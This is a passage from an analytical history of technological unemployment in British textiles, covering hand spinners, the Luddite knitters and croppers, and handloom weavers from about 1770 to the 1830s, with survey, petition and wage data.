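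In about 1770, the farming writer Arthur Young published accounts of three journeys around England. Women could find work in most of the places he described, and in more than half of them they were spinning. Frederick Eden's three-volume study of the poor, published in 1797, covered fewer places, and only a handful of them had little or only seasonal work for women.

The third survey dates from the early 1830s, when a royal commission was preparing to reform the Poor Law, the system under which parishes supported their poor. It asked local officials and clergy what work their parish had for women and children. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied:

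- 34% reported little or irregular work for women
- 19% reported seasonal work, and some of these are also in the 34%
- 14% reported no work for women at all

Allowing for the overlap, between half and two-thirds of the parishes reported a shortage of women's work. At least a third did not, so such work had not vanished everywhere.

The 1830s survey and Young's covered different sets of places, which could create a false appearance of decline, so Schneider also compared only the places that appear in both. Around 1770 all of them had work for women, and only one was reported to have little or irregular work. More than 40% had spinning. By the 1830s there were no reports of spinning in any of them, half had little or irregular work for women, and over 20% had only seasonal work.

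This comparison is the best evidence in the study because it rules out the possibility that Young happened to visit busier places, but the two sources may still differ in what people chose to write down. Young was a traveller looking for signs of industry, while the men who answered the commission were often paying for poor relief and had a reason to explain why it cost so much. However, a number of parishes mentioned the loss of spinning even though the commission did not ask about it.

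The percentages are shares of parishes, not of women, so a village of 200 people counts as much as a town of 5,000. One clergyman could have used "little work" to mean two days a week and another to mean two months a year. The sample covers only about a tenth of the roughly 15,000 parishes in England and Wales.

They also contain little evidence of what happened to particular women. Someone who was 20 in 1770 would have been 84 in 1834. Older women in the 1830s may well have spun wool or flax when they were young, but many of the younger ones had never had the chance. Much of the shortage in 1834 was therefore a loss to entrants, who could not earn money in the villages where their grandmothers could have. The falling pay and the complaints of the 1790s are better evidence of what happened to incumbents.

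The attrition test also doesn't show how existing spinners fared. The national decline took around 60 years, longer than a working life, so in principle hand spinning could have disappeared as older spinners stopped working and girls stopped learning it. The decline was faster within each fibre and district, but no one has good enough headcounts to measure it. In any case, women who kept spinning lost income as the piece rate fell.

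### What else was changing

Eden's survey found few places where women lacked work, even though by 1797 machines had been spinning cotton for two decades and wool spinning was in trouble in several counties. One explanation is that most hand spinners worked in wool and flax, where the heaviest losses were still to come. Another is that war with France was keeping farms busy. After the war ended in 1815, grain prices fell and farmers in the grain-growing counties cut back on labour.

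Humphries and Schneider acknowledge that demand for labour on arable farms was falling while spinning disappeared. England's population also roughly doubled between 1770 and 1834, so more people were competing for farm work. The introduction to Pinchbeck's *Women workers and the Industrial Revolution, 1750-1850* adds another factor, enclosure, which turned common land into private farms. Village women lost places to graze animals and gather fuel, so they needed wages more just as farm work for them became scarce.

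Part of the spinning that individual counties lost had also moved elsewhere. In the eastern counties, pay was low in the 1790s, while the wool trade was shifting to Yorkshire. Suffolk would have lost the work even if Yorkshire's women had been spinning the yarn by hand, though the work would have stayed in Britain.

Poverty among spinners predated the machines. *The Industrial Revolution* notes that in 1766 some spinners in Chippenham and Calne, two Wiltshire cloth towns, already needed parish relief. The rising cost of relief before 1834 is therefore weak evidence for the effect of machines, although Humphries and Schneider say many people at the time blamed the increase partly on the loss of spinning.

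Machines ended hand spinning, and with a 100-fold advantage they would have done so whatever happened to farming. But the surveys can't show how much of the shortage of *other* work in 1834 came from the farm slump. The two problems also made each other worse. Women had spun during the months when there was no farm work, so once spinning was gone, a bad year on the farms left them with nothing to fall back on.

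### Did women choose to stop?

Some economists argue instead that women's paid work declined because men's wages rose, so families could afford to have the wife at home, and many preferred it. In the best-known version, the economic historian Jan de Vries argues that households sent more of their members out to earn from the 17th century onwards so that they could buy more goods. From about the middle of the 19th century, he argues, wives withdrew from paid work to provide a cleaner and more comfortable home.

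Some evidence suggests that some spinners gave up the work by choice. *The Industrial Revolution* describes places in the 1790s where better pay for weaving had made women and children so independent that they were unwilling to "rival a woollen jenny". A weaver's wife in such a district might have been glad to give up badly paid spinning.

Humphries and Schneider object that women lost spinning work before men's earnings rose substantially, so most families can't have been responding to higher wages. De Vries himself dates the withdrawal to after 1850, too late to explain the parishes' answers in the 1830s. The parishes also reported a lack of work for women. If women had been turning work down, one would expect farmers to complain that they couldn't find women to hire.

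Choice may still explain a good deal in the better-off weaving districts, and more after 1850. It is a poor explanation for the farming counties of the south and east, where men's wages were low and families were asking the parish for help. Women's paid work did not fall everywhere. *Did women have an industrious revolution?* uses Old Bailey court records to estimate how Londoners spent their time, and finds that women there did slightly more paid work in 1830 than in the 1750s.

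### Underemployment and the family

Few hand spinners became unemployed in the modern sense of having no job and looking for one. A woman who spun for 120 days a year and worked in the fields for 60, for example, would have lost two-thirds of her working days when the spinning ended, but an observer at harvest time would still have found her at work. Schneider describes a mixture of complete unemployment and widespread underemployment. The parish answers fit that description, since far more of them mention irregular or seasonal work than no work at all.

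The loss was also easy to overlook because households absorbed it. A woman without work usually still had a husband or father, and her family became poorer but nobody counted her as unemployed. Single women, who could just about support themselves by spinning, lost some of their independence. According to the 2023 version of Schneider's study, the damage probably varied between families, depending on who lived in the household and what other work was nearby.

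Schneider suggests that the loss of spinning helped to make the male breadwinner family normal, and was probably an important reason why women's paid employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s. The first claim is plausible, because many families had to depend on one man's wage well before men's wages were high enough to support a family. The second is much harder to test, because by 1900 no woman of working age had lost work as a hand spinner, and employers, trade unions and the law had also kept many women out of paid work.

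## The Luddites: stocking knitters and croppers, 1811 to 1817

The Luddites are much better known than the hand spinners, although there were far fewer of them. The University of Cambridge (2012), summarising research by the historian Richard Jones, puts them at no more than a couple of thousand people in a textile industry of a million. Only some of them hated new machines, although they have become the standard example of workers who did. Two trades with different problems did most of the machine-breaking. Framework knitters in the Midlands broke stocking frames, which had existed for more than two centuries and gave them their living. Croppers in Yorkshire broke newer machines that did their job without them, so theirs is much more plausibly a case of technological unemployment.

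### From Arnold to York Castle

The movement began in February 1811, when knitters in Arnold, a village near Nottingham, got into workshops and removed the jack-wires, without which a stocking frame cannot knit. Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, writes that they left the wires in local churches as "hostages" for fair prices. This achieved nothing, and on 11 March a crowd of knitters gathered in Nottingham market place to complain to the hosiers, the merchants who gave out the work and sold the stockings. Magistrates dispersed the crowd, and that night some of the knitters went to Arnold and destroyed about 60 frames.

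The attacks stopped over the summer and resumed in the autumn, after a bad harvest. The attackers now claimed to serve Ned Ludd, a name that Griffin traces to a Ned Lud who had broken frames in Leicester in 1779. In November a group attacked a hosier's house at Bulwell, and the defenders shot one attacker dead. The others forced their way in and smashed the furniture and all the wide frames, but left the standard frames alone.

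Roberts (2017), in *Rural Luddism and the makeshift economy of the Nottinghamshire Framework Knitters*, counts 151 incidents by the end of February 1812, all but 27 of them in Nottinghamshire. The Home Secretary, Richard Ryder, told the Commons that the government had sent 900 cavalry and 1,000 infantry to Nottingham in under four weeks, more than any local disturbance had ever required (Hansard, 14 February 1812). Across the country, the number of troops eventually reached 12,000. Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, points out that this was far more than Wellington had taken to fight the French in Portugal and Spain in 1808.

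Early in 1812 the attacks spread to Lancashire and Cheshire, where crowds targeted power looms, and to the West Riding of Yorkshire. The Yorkshire croppers first attacked small workshops around Huddersfield, then the large mills. On 9 April about 300 people wrecked Joseph Foster's mill at Horbury. Two nights later between 130 and 150 marched on Rawfolds Mill, whose owner, William Cartwright, had been sleeping there for six weeks in case of an attack. According to Jones's *Yorkshire's Luddites* in History Today, he had five soldiers and four of his own workers with him, strengthened doors, spiked rollers, and acid to pour on anyone who got inside. The attackers failed to get in, and two of them died of their wounds after the defenders fired about 140 rounds in 20 minutes.

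On 28 April four men ambushed another mill owner, William Horsfall, as he rode home from Huddersfield market. He died two days later. After that the Yorkshire Luddites mostly raided houses for weapons, and by the winter the movement there was over.

Until March 1812, the maximum penalty for breaking a stocking frame was 14 years' transportation to a penal colony. Parliament then made it punishable by death, in an *Act for the more exemplary Punishment* of frame-breakers that ran until March 1814. The Act also required anyone who had another person's frame at home to report any damage to the owner within 24 hours and to a magistrate within 48. It covered machinery for making stockings and lace, so it did not apply to breaking shearing frames in Yorkshire. The poet Lord Byron, whose family seat was in Nottinghamshire, opposed the bill in his first speech in the House of Lords. He told the Lords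 they were about to value a man's life "at something less than the price of a stocking-frame", according to Hansard for 27 February 1812.

Most of the men who were hanged had been convicted of other crimes. In March 1812 a court at Nottingham sentenced seven men to transportation. A special court at Lancaster passed eight death sentences, four for food rioting and four for burning a factory. At York Castle in January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men, three of them for Horsfall's murder. The last big attack came in June 1816, when knitters from the Nottingham area wrecked a lace factory in Loughborough, and seven men were hanged for it. *Luddite frame breaking*, on Knitting Together, a website about the history of the Midland knitting industry, puts the damage at £6,000.

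### The knitters and their old machine

A knitter worked a stocking frame by hand, usually at home or in a small workshop. The frame had changed very little, and according to *The Industrial Revolution*, conditions in the trade had hardly altered in the 60 years before 1812. The knitters' trade had not existed without frames, so they were not trying to return to a time before them.

The knitters were angry about money. Hosiers paid them by the piece and had been cutting the rate. Most knitters also had to rent their frames, either from the hosier or from an investor who had no other connection with the trade. Rent took a larger share of a knitter's earnings in bad weeks. A frame rent of a shilling a week, for example, took a tenth of his earnings when he made ten shillings, but a quarter when he made four. Roberts found that the knitters' own friendly societies, which insured members against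 sickness, had invested their funds in stocking frames, so a cut in frame rents also cut the value of the knitters' insurance.

Some employers also paid in goods, such as shoes, cloth or food, and charged too much for them. John Smith, the MP for Nottingham, told the Commons that this could reduce a weekly wage of twenty shillings to fifteen. In a correction recorded in Hansard for 25 February 1812, he said that only the smaller masters did this.

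Knitters also had two grievances about how the work was done. The first was the "cut-up", a stocking cut from a broad piece of fabric made on a wide frame and then sewn together. A good stocking came off the frame already in the shape of a leg. Cut-ups were cheaper but came apart more easily, and knitters thought they were ruining the trade's reputation. The second was the employment of "colts", workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship the law required. Colts worked for less, and many were women.

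Technology played some part in the dispute, because wide frames did save some labour. Byron told the Lords that with one kind of frame "one man performed the work of many" and that the others were left to starve. He also gave other explanations, above all the long war with France. The attackers at Bulwell chose the wide frames, but elsewhere Luddites also broke standard frames if the knitter was working below the agreed rate. Breaking standard frames makes sense as a way to enforce that rate, but not as a protest against a new machine.

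The timing of the attacks also points to trade rather than technology. Ryder told the Commons that South America had opened to British goods about four years earlier. Hosiers took on every knitter they could find, and investors with no experience of the trade bought frames to rent out. Two years later the market failed, leaving too many knitters and frames. Meanwhile, the war had closed much of Europe to British goods. Binfield (2004), in *Writings of the Luddites*, particularly emphasizes the Orders in Council, the British government's restrictions on trade with France and countries friendly to it. Smith, who knew Nottingham, said he had never seen so much misery as on his last visit, and he thought the decay of trade was the main cause.

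Both sides tried to negotiate. At a public meeting on 26 March 1811, two weeks after the first attack, hosiers condemned the violence and agreed to restore the old piece rates, but not all of them did so. In December the knitters and hosiers negotiated again, partly through letters in the two Nottingham newspapers, but failed to agree on a return to earlier rates and rents. A hosier who paid the full rate risked losing business to one who didn't, so an agreement was of little use unless nearly everyone kept to it. The attacks resumed each time some employers broke their word.

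### Thirty more years of low pay

The knitting trade grew over the next three decades, which suggests that the frames were not putting knitters out of work. Knitting Together's *The 1844 Royal Commission* gives 29,595 stocking frames in use in 1812 and 48,482 in 1844, an increase of 64%. Most knitters still worked at home, and *The Framework Knitters of Derbyshire* (Higgens, 1951) describes this practice as lasting well into the second half of the 19th century.

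The Luddites broke about 1,000 frames, or 3% of those in Britain by the first of these counts. Postles (2019) reports that 39% of the frames were in Leicestershire and 32% in Nottinghamshire, yet over four-fifths of the early incidents took place in Nottinghamshire. Leicestershire saw few attacks, and Roberts notes that some of the frames broken outside Nottinghamshire seem to have belonged to unpopular Nottingham hosiers.

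The growth in frames did not make the knitters better off. An average Nottingham knitter in 1714 earned 10 shillings and 6 pence for a four-day week, according to Knitting Together's *In the Doldrums 1810*. Around 1811, the two-thirds of knitters who made coarser goods earned about 7 shillings a week when they had work, at a time when a large loaf of bread cost more than a shilling. Pay for basic stockings stayed at around 7 shillings in the following decades. Food had been unusually expensive in 1811–12, so the same money probably bought more by the 1840s, but the wage was still very poor. British History Online's *The City of Leicester* describes only brief recoveries in the 1820s and 1830s, each in one part of the trade.

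In 1843 more than 25,000 knitters signed a petition to Parliament about low wages, unemployment, frame rents, imports and, by then, new machinery. *The Industrial Revolution* blames their long poverty on a surplus of workers, which let employers impose almost any terms, and on frame rents that knitters had to pay whatever happened. Rents may also have helped create the surplus, because someone who owned ten frames but had enough work for only six knitters could collect more rent by sharing the work among ten.

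The knitters therefore suffered decades of underemployment and low pay while their trade grew, so the number of frames alone is a misleading measure of how they fared. Their poverty is good evidence that a trade can grow without benefiting its workers, but it is weak evidence for technological unemployment, because no machine replaced them in these years.

### The croppers' new machines

Croppers finished woollen cloth after it was woven and cleaned. They raised the nap, the loose fibres on its surface, and cut it level to leave the cloth smooth. Their shears were about four feet long and weighed 40 pounds or more, and a slip could spoil an expensive piece of cloth. Croppers served a seven-year apprenticeship and were well paid.

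Two machines threatened the croppers. The gig mill raised the nap, and the shearing frame cut it. Neither was completely new in 1812. A mid-16th-century law from the reign of Edward VI had banned gig mills, and the croppers believed it still protected them. Binfield says the shearing frame could not match the quality of hand cropping but needed much less skill. Employers could therefore replace croppers with cheaper workers if customers would accept a poorer finish.

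Croppers in the west of England, where they were known as shearmen, had fought the same machines ten years earlier. When employers in Wiltshire installed them in 1802, the shearmen went on strike, sent threatening letters, and burned mills, barns and hayricks. Hobsbawm suggests that croppers resisted for longer than most trades because they were skilled and well organised, and could still control much of the hiring after machines had taken over some of the work.

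### The petition of 1817

The best numbers on the croppers come from a petition that cloth dressers in and around Leeds sent to the House of Commons. Hansard for 11 February 1817 prints it in full. In 1806, the petitioners said, Yorkshire had only five gig mills and no more than 100 pairs of shears worked by machinery. By 1817 it had 72 gig mills and 1,462 such pairs of shears, both about a 14-fold increase.

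They also counted the men in their trade three times in six months:

| Date | No work | Some work | Full work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 August 1816 | 1,043 (31%) | 1,380 (41%) | 922 (28%) | 3,345 |
| 28 October 1816 | 1,166 (35%) | 1,352 (40%) | 860 (25%) | 3,378 |
| 3 February 1817 | 1,170 (35%) | 1,445 (43%) | 763 (23%) | 3,378 |

By February 1817 fewer than one cropper in four had full work. Those with only some work averaged between five and ten shillings a week, about what a Midland knitter of coarse stockings made in a full week. If they worked half a week on average, the total work available, full and partial, would have employed about 1,490 croppers full time, or 44% of the men.

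Attrition cannot explain these figures. The count presumably excluded croppers who had died or left the trade for good, so the 1,170 were trained croppers who still wanted to work in the trade. Unlike the reports on women's work in the 1830s, the petition describes harm to workers already in the trade.

These figures come only from the petitioners, who had a reason to exaggerate because they wanted Parliament to restrict the machines. Nobody appears to have checked the count, and a man with four days' work could have gone into either of the last two columns. However, the figures don't look invented. The number with no work barely rose between October and February, and someone making up a crisis would probably have made it grow faster.

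The slump after the Napoleonic Wars makes it even harder to attribute the distress to machines. Nearly a third of a million soldiers returned to civilian life in 1816 and 1817, according to Griffin, just as prices for farm produce and manufactured goods collapsed. The slump could cause deep distress even where no machine was replacing workers, as in the knitting villages. Roberts finds that the share of the population receiving poor relief rose from 12% in 1813 to 36% in 1816–17 in Arnold, and from 3.4% to 33% in Basford.

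By a rough calculation, Yorkshire had gained enough machine-worked shears to account for the croppers' unemployment. A hand cropper used one pair of shears, and the county had gained 1,362 machine-worked pairs since 1806. If each pair cut about as much cloth as a man could, they replaced the labour of 1,362 croppers, less the workers who tended them. That is close to the 1,170 croppers with no work. But the calculation does not show how much of the unemployment the machines caused, because they may have worked faster or slower than a man, some were probably idle in the slump, and the gig mills also took work away.

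The slump and the machines probably both mattered. The slump probably caused the 17% fall in the number of men in full work between August and February, because machines don't spread that fast. But slumps normally end, and employers who had bought shearing frames would not need to hire all the croppers back afterwards.

The petitioners also argued that if every mill used the machines, this would not cause "a single additional piece of cloth to be sold". They exaggerated, but their reasoning was good. Cropping was only one step in making cloth. If it made up a tenth of the price and machines halved its cost, cloth would be only 5% cheaper, but sales would have to double to keep every cropper in work.

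The croppers said that they could not find other jobs because of "the present depressed state of trade". This was a claim about conditions in 1817, and it did not assume that the amount of work in the world was fixed. They were less convincing when they said that machines finished cloth no more cheaply than men did, because mill owners had kept installing the machines at their own expense.

Three MPs replied. Lord Lascelles, who presented the petition, had already told the croppers not to expect much, because Britain had to compete with foreign cloth. Henry Brougham, a leading opposition MP, said that restricting machinery would be "as impolitic as it would be impracticable". Lord Castlereagh, the Foreign Secretary, praised the petitioners' respectful tone and said nothing about their unemployment. The House ordered the petition to "lie on the table" and took no further action on it that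 day.

Brougham conceded that machines were now causing severe distress, because people who lost work in one branch of industry could not find it in another. Five years earlier, the Earl of Lauderdale had told the Lords, in discussing the knitters, that he was certain better machinery soon led to more demand for labour in the same trade. That did not happen for the croppers. The number of knitting frames did grow, but the knitters' wages did not improve.

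The croppers also asked for permission to emigrate, because the law barred skilled workers in manufacturing from taking their trade abroad. Parliament had refused to protect their jobs, and it was also stopping them from looking for similar ones in other countries. Brougham thought this was very hard on them. Lascelles offered little hope of a change, again because of foreign competition.

### After 1817

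There is little evidence of what happened to the croppers next. *Cloth Dressers*, a page on the schools history website Spartacus Educational, says that few of them could find work in the woollen industry by the 1820s. This fits the trend in the petition, but it is a single sentence about a whole trade, and it does not show how many found other jobs, what those jobs paid, or how many depended on their families or the parish.

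Most of them were probably too young to retire. A man who finished his apprenticeship at 21 in 1806 was 32 when the croppers sent their petition, with perhaps 30 years of work ahead of him. Some may have tended the new machines, but employers installed those partly to use fewer and less skilled workers. Others probably became labourers as trade recovered. Under this report's definition of technological unemployment, a cropper who ended up carrying bricks for half his old wage had not found comparable work.

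The croppers' case is therefore strong evidence that machines displaced workers, and fairly strong evidence that people already in the trade were unemployed for at least a few years. Some were probably unemployed for the rest of their lives, but this is unproven. Even if all 3,378 croppers had lost their jobs permanently, they were only about one in 300 of the million people working in British textiles.

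### Why they broke machines

Hobsbawm wrote his essay against historians who treated Luddism as blind rage. He distinguished two kinds of machine-breaking. In one, workers attacked machines that were replacing them. In the other, they had nothing against the machine but broke it because it was valuable to an employer they were in dispute with. He called the second kind "collective bargaining by riot" and thought the Midland knitters were a clear example.

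He begins his explanation with the difficulty of holding a strike. Knitters were scattered over dozens of villages and had no savings to live on. If one stopped work, the hosier could give the yarn to another, but he could get no stockings from a broken frame. Hobsbawm quotes an 1814 letter from the town clerk of Nottingham about a strike against the firm J. and George Ray. Most of its knitters owned their frames, so they could hurt the firm just by refusing to work. Other firms rented out frames and had "entire control of their workmen", and the clerk thought that destroying the frames was the most effective weapon against them.

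This also explains why knitters attacked other knitters' workplaces. Roberts describes Luddism as partly a war on those who accepted low rates, made cut-ups or worked without an apprenticeship. Some attackers seem to have singled out frames worked by women.

E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), wanted to rescue the stocking knitter and the "Luddite cropper" from "the enormous condescension of posterity". He accepted that their hostility to industry might have been backward-looking, but argued that their aims made sense given their experience. He thought the crisis came when Parliament abandoned the old laws on wages, apprenticeship and machinery, and left working people to the free market. The timing supports him, since Parliament repealed old restrictions on the woollen trade in 1809, three years before the Yorkshire attacks.

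Adrian Randall also sees the Luddites as defending established rules, and traces that defence back through earlier disputes in the woollen trade. Binfield finds the same idea in the Luddites' letters, especially those from the Midlands, which often read like legal documents. A royal charter of 1663 had allowed the knitters' company to fine people who made bad goods and to destroy the goods, so a knitter who smashed a frame making cut-ups could believe he was enforcing the law.

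Thompson went further and suggested that the Nottinghamshire Luddites and the lawful campaign led by Gravener Henson, a Nottingham knitter, might have had the same organisation behind them. Roberts thinks this is unlikely. Henson's petition to Parliament attracted 2,629 signatures in Nottingham and only 2,078 in the rest of the county, although about three-quarters of the frames were outside the town. Interest in petitions was lowest in the villages where most of the frame-breaking took place. Luddites also went on breaking frames while others were negotiating, which suggests that nobody was in full control.

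Malcolm Thomis, in his 1970 book on the Luddites, put more weight on the war and its damage to trade. He also argued that once frame-breaking carried the death penalty, professional criminals took over from honest craftsmen. Roberts doubts that the two groups were so distinct. James Towle, who led the Loughborough attack, had been a Luddite from the start. He was a knitter with a wife and several young children, and he had been out of work and was pawning his clothes.

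Low piece rates, frame rents and cut-ups had existed for years before 1811, so they can't by themselves explain why the violence began then. Roberts's own explanation is that knitters were also losing other support they had relied on in their villages. Landowners had enclosed the commons where villagers grazed animals and gathered free firewood worth about a month's wages a year. Poor relief was low and bread was expensive. The hand spinners had been in a similar position. Roberts admits that it is difficult to connect enclosure directly to particular attacks.

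Navickas, in *Luddism, Incendiarism, and the Defence of Rural ‘Task-scapes’ in 1812*, finds that industrial and farming disputes also overlapped in Yorkshire. In May 1812 someone burned a threshing machine at Soothill, and the local postmaster blamed the croppers for a nearby fire at about the same time.

Jones, the least sympathetic, argues that the Luddites, especially the croppers, were an elite protecting their privileges at the expense of people who gained from cheaper cloth. He adds that the machines "released workers" for other parts of a growing economy. He is right that most textile workers never joined, and that the croppers' apprenticeship rules kept others out of a good trade. But the number of men who risked hanging is a poor measure of how many the machines hurt. The croppers' earlier petition, in 1816, had 3,625 signatures. And in February 1817, as even Brougham admitted, the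 economy was not taking up the workers the machines had released. The croppers' high pay also made their jobs harder to replace, because fewer other jobs were as good.

### Did machine-breaking win anything?

The knitters won concessions that didn't last. Years of complaint had achieved little, but in March 1811, two weeks after the first frames were broken, the hosiers promised to restore piece rates. In Derbyshire the hosiers gave way just over a week after the attacks began there, and Roberts thinks this is why the violence did not spread further into the county. Many other hosiers also came to terms for a time. But the slump and the surplus of knitters remained, and pay in the coarse trade was no better a generation later.

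It is hard to tell how much the Luddites achieved even in 1812. Binfield lists several reasons why the attacks ended, including soldiers, spies, some concessions on wages, slightly cheaper food, and the repeal of the Orders in Council, which reopened foreign markets. Any improvement in the knitters' position that summer could have come from cheaper food and the reopened markets rather than from the attacks.

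The Yorkshire croppers cleared away machines for a short time. Griffin reports that within a fortnight of the attacks reaching Leeds, most shearing frames outside the largest mills were broken or out of use, because many owners had dismantled their own. Fear spread to people who had not been attacked. Matthew Tomlinson, a farmer near Wakefield, wrote in his diary that April that his neighbours were taking down their threshing machines, though he didn't believe any farm worker in the area was unemployed. Tomlinson kept his machine running and sat up with a gun to guard his grain.

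None of this delayed the machines for long. Five years later Yorkshire had 1,462 pairs of machine-worked shears. Jones concludes that the Luddites failed completely. Hobsbawm agrees that they could not have stopped industrial capitalism, but thinks machine-breaking was at least as effective as anything else such workers could have tried.

Hobsbawm thinks the farm labourers of 1830 were probably the most effective machine-breakers, because threshing machines did not return in anything like their old numbers. His example from the croppers' own trade is Wiltshire, where most employers did not install the machines for several years after the violence of 1802. According to a petition of 1816, the town of Trowbridge had no gig mills or shearing frames during the war, but their number was by then growing every day. The delay was therefore up to 14 years. If careers lasted 40 years, about a third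 of the shearmen would have finished their working lives in that time without ever competing with the machines. The benefit to the trade as a whole was smaller if it went on training apprentices for jobs that were about to disappear. Hobsbawm also doubts that anyone can tell how much of the delay the shearmen caused, since some employers had not wanted the machines either.

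## Handloom weavers and British wages, 1780 to 1850

Britain had about 240,000 cotton handloom weavers in the 1820s, roughly 70 times the number of croppers in the Leeds petition, but only about 3,000 by 1862. Economists who doubt that new technology always helps workers rely heavily on the example of these weavers, partly because their pay collapsed while wages across Britain were hardly growing. Whether machines caused either the collapse in weavers' pay or the slow growth in wages is less clear than it seems.

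### Cheap yarn made weavers scarce

Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 18th century but only 300 by about 1795, according to Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). No machine had yet sped up weaving as much, so all the extra yarn went to handloom weavers, and merchants had to pay more to find enough of them.

Plain cotton weaving was quick to learn, took little money to start, and could be done at home, so thousands took it up, including many former spinners. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond thought riots against spinning machines stopped after 1779 because weaving could employ anyone who had lost work in spinning. That may be true of Lancashire, but cotton weaving was no help to a wool spinner in a Suffolk village with no cotton trade.

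Historians disagree about when the weavers' "golden age" was. Acemoglu and Johnson date it to about 1780–1800 and repeat an estimate that a weaver could then earn 40 shillings in a four-day week. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, calculates weavers' pay by subtracting the cost of the yarn and the manufacturer's costs and income from the price of a piece of cloth. By this method, weavers earned about as much as building labourers in the late 1780s and early 1790s. They then earned much more than labourers for some 20 years, and two or three times as much at the peak.

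If Allen's dates are right, the boom helped bring about the power loom. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who knew nothing about machinery, designed one in 1784 after meeting some Manchester men. He was encouraged by a chess-playing automaton on show in London, which was later exposed as a fraud. He spent about £30,000 on his looms and never made them profitable. William Horrocks of Stockport patented the first commercially successful design in 1803.

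Allowing for stoppages, Horrocks's loom laid about 35 threads a minute across the cloth, compared with 65 for a good hand weaver. But a factory could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day, and the women who tended it earned less than handloom weavers at the time. Another new machine stiffened the yarn with flour paste before it went on the loom, so one worker with an assistant could manage two looms.

Allen calculates that at the prices of 1800–14 a power loom had to reach 38 threads a minute, close to what Horrocks achieved, to earn a normal profit. If weavers had earned only a labourer's wage, cloth would have been cheaper and the loom would have needed about 64. Inventors would have had to spend much more before they saw any return, and Allen thinks they might never have spent it.

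High pay may have made the weavers' jobs easier to lose to machines, and the linen industry in Ulster offers some support for this. Power looms needed only small changes to weave linen, yet in the 1840s manufacturers there still used hand weavers, whom they could hire for about a shilling a day. They switched to power looms after the Famine, when the population fell and wages rose.

### How many weavers there were and what they earned

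Most of the figures come from George Wood, a statistician who compiled them in 1910. Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce his estimates for the British cotton industry, from which these are a selection, with totals added:

| Year | Handloom weavers | Factory workers, including spinners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | 60,000 | 168,000 |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 | 274,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 | 366,000 |
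| 1831 | 240,000 | 187,000 | 427,000 |
| 1839 | 135,000 | 259,000 | 394,000 |
| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 | 371,000 |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 | 455,000 |

The early numbers are rough. Wood gives exactly 240,000 weavers for every year he lists between 1820 and 1831, which looks more like an assumption than a count. Edward Baines, who wrote a history of the industry in 1835, put the number at 250,000 in 1834, whereas Wood's estimates imply about 200,000 for that year. Duncan Bythell, who published a history of the handloom weavers in 1969, considered a peak of 200,000 to 250,000 reasonable.

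As the handloom weavers disappeared, the total number of jobs in cotton fell by 13% between 1831 and 1850. By 1862 there were 28,000 more jobs than in 1831, so a comparison of only those two years would miss the earlier fall.

According to Wood, handloom weavers earned an average of 20 shillings a week in 1806, 8 shillings and 3 pence in 1820, and 6 shillings and 3 pence in 1830. Factory workers earned about 10 shillings in both 1806 and 1820, so weavers went from earning about twice as much as factory workers to about a fifth less.

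Wood also collected figures for a family of six, including three children, near Colne in Lancashire. The family could earn 52 shillings a week from weaving in 1814, 25 in 1819 and 12 in 1833. Rent, loom repairs and similar costs took a tenth of its earnings in 1814 and more than a third in 1833, when less than 8 shillings a week was left. Frame rents were likewise hardest on knitters in bad times. The comparison with 1814 slightly exaggerates the long-run fall, because 1814 was an exceptional year and food later became cheaper.

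A parliamentary committee of 1835 measured the weavers' pay in food. Between 1797 and 1804, a weaver's weekly income of nearly 27 shillings could buy 100 pounds of flour or 55 pounds of meat. By 1818–25, a weaver's weekly income bought over 60% less food, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Weavers supplied some of the evidence while petitioning for help, and Bythell warns that they may have exaggerated. But the Hammonds found similar accounts from people who had no sympathy for the weavers.

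### Pay fell before power looms were common

Acemoglu and Johnson link the fall in pay mainly to the power loom, but their own figures suggest that power looms arrived too late to explain most of the early fall. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. By 1820 a power loom was about as fast as a hand weaver, according to Allen, but ran for perhaps 78 hours a week while the weaver worked about 48. All the power looms together could therefore do the work of some 23,000 full-time hand weavers, about a tenth of the number in the trade. Average pay had already fallen by 59% since 1806.

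Near Oldham, a weaver's pay for a 63-hour week fell from 13 shillings and 9 pence in 1814 to 6 shillings and 6 pence in 1817. It recovered to 10 shillings in 1819 but did not reach that level again up to 1833. The sudden fall points to the same post-war slump that hit the croppers, and weaving was one of the easiest trades for returning soldiers to enter.

Easy entry had been a problem for longer. Wood's estimates imply that the trade gained 56,000 weavers between 1806 and 1820, while pay was falling. High wages had drawn in families from the countryside, and Irish migrants took up the loom too. Even Lancashire's reduced rates might look attractive to a hand weaver who could earn only a shilling a day in Ireland. The weavers had no effective way to keep newcomers out, so a merchant who wanted to cut the piece rate could usually find somebody willing to accept it.

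The weavers' response to lower rates probably made their situation worse. Bythell describes them working harder as the rate for each piece fell, and by the 1830s people spoke of them working 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. This made sense for a family that had to pay the rent, but when thousands of families did it, the extra cloth pushed the price down further.

The power loom became a much bigger threat to hand weavers in the 1820s. An improved design of 1822 raised its speed, and the number of looms grew fastest in 1824 and 1825. By 1833 Britain had at least 100,000 power looms. Even at the speed of 1820 looms, they could do the work of over 160,000 hand weavers.

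Estimates of how much more a factory worker could produce than a handloom weaver vary widely. The historian David Landes, drawing on Baines, says that by the mid-1820s one boy with two power looms could make up to 15 times as much cloth as a weaver at home. Allen's figures for speed and hours give a ratio of about four. Either would have been enough to prevent the recovery in handloom weavers' pay that might otherwise have followed the post-war slump.

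### Why people stayed at the loom

If Wood's figures are roughly right, people were still entering the trade long after it had stopped paying well. If careers lasted 40 years, about 6,000 of the 240,000 weavers would have retired or died each year, so keeping the number steady from 1820 to 1831 would have taken about 66,000 recruits. Many were probably weavers' children, who learned at home and started earning for the family at once.

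The number of weavers then fell by 44% between 1831 and 1839, whereas attrition alone would have reduced it by about 20%. Many weavers must therefore have left the trade before the end of their working lives. The decline was slow at first and then very fast.

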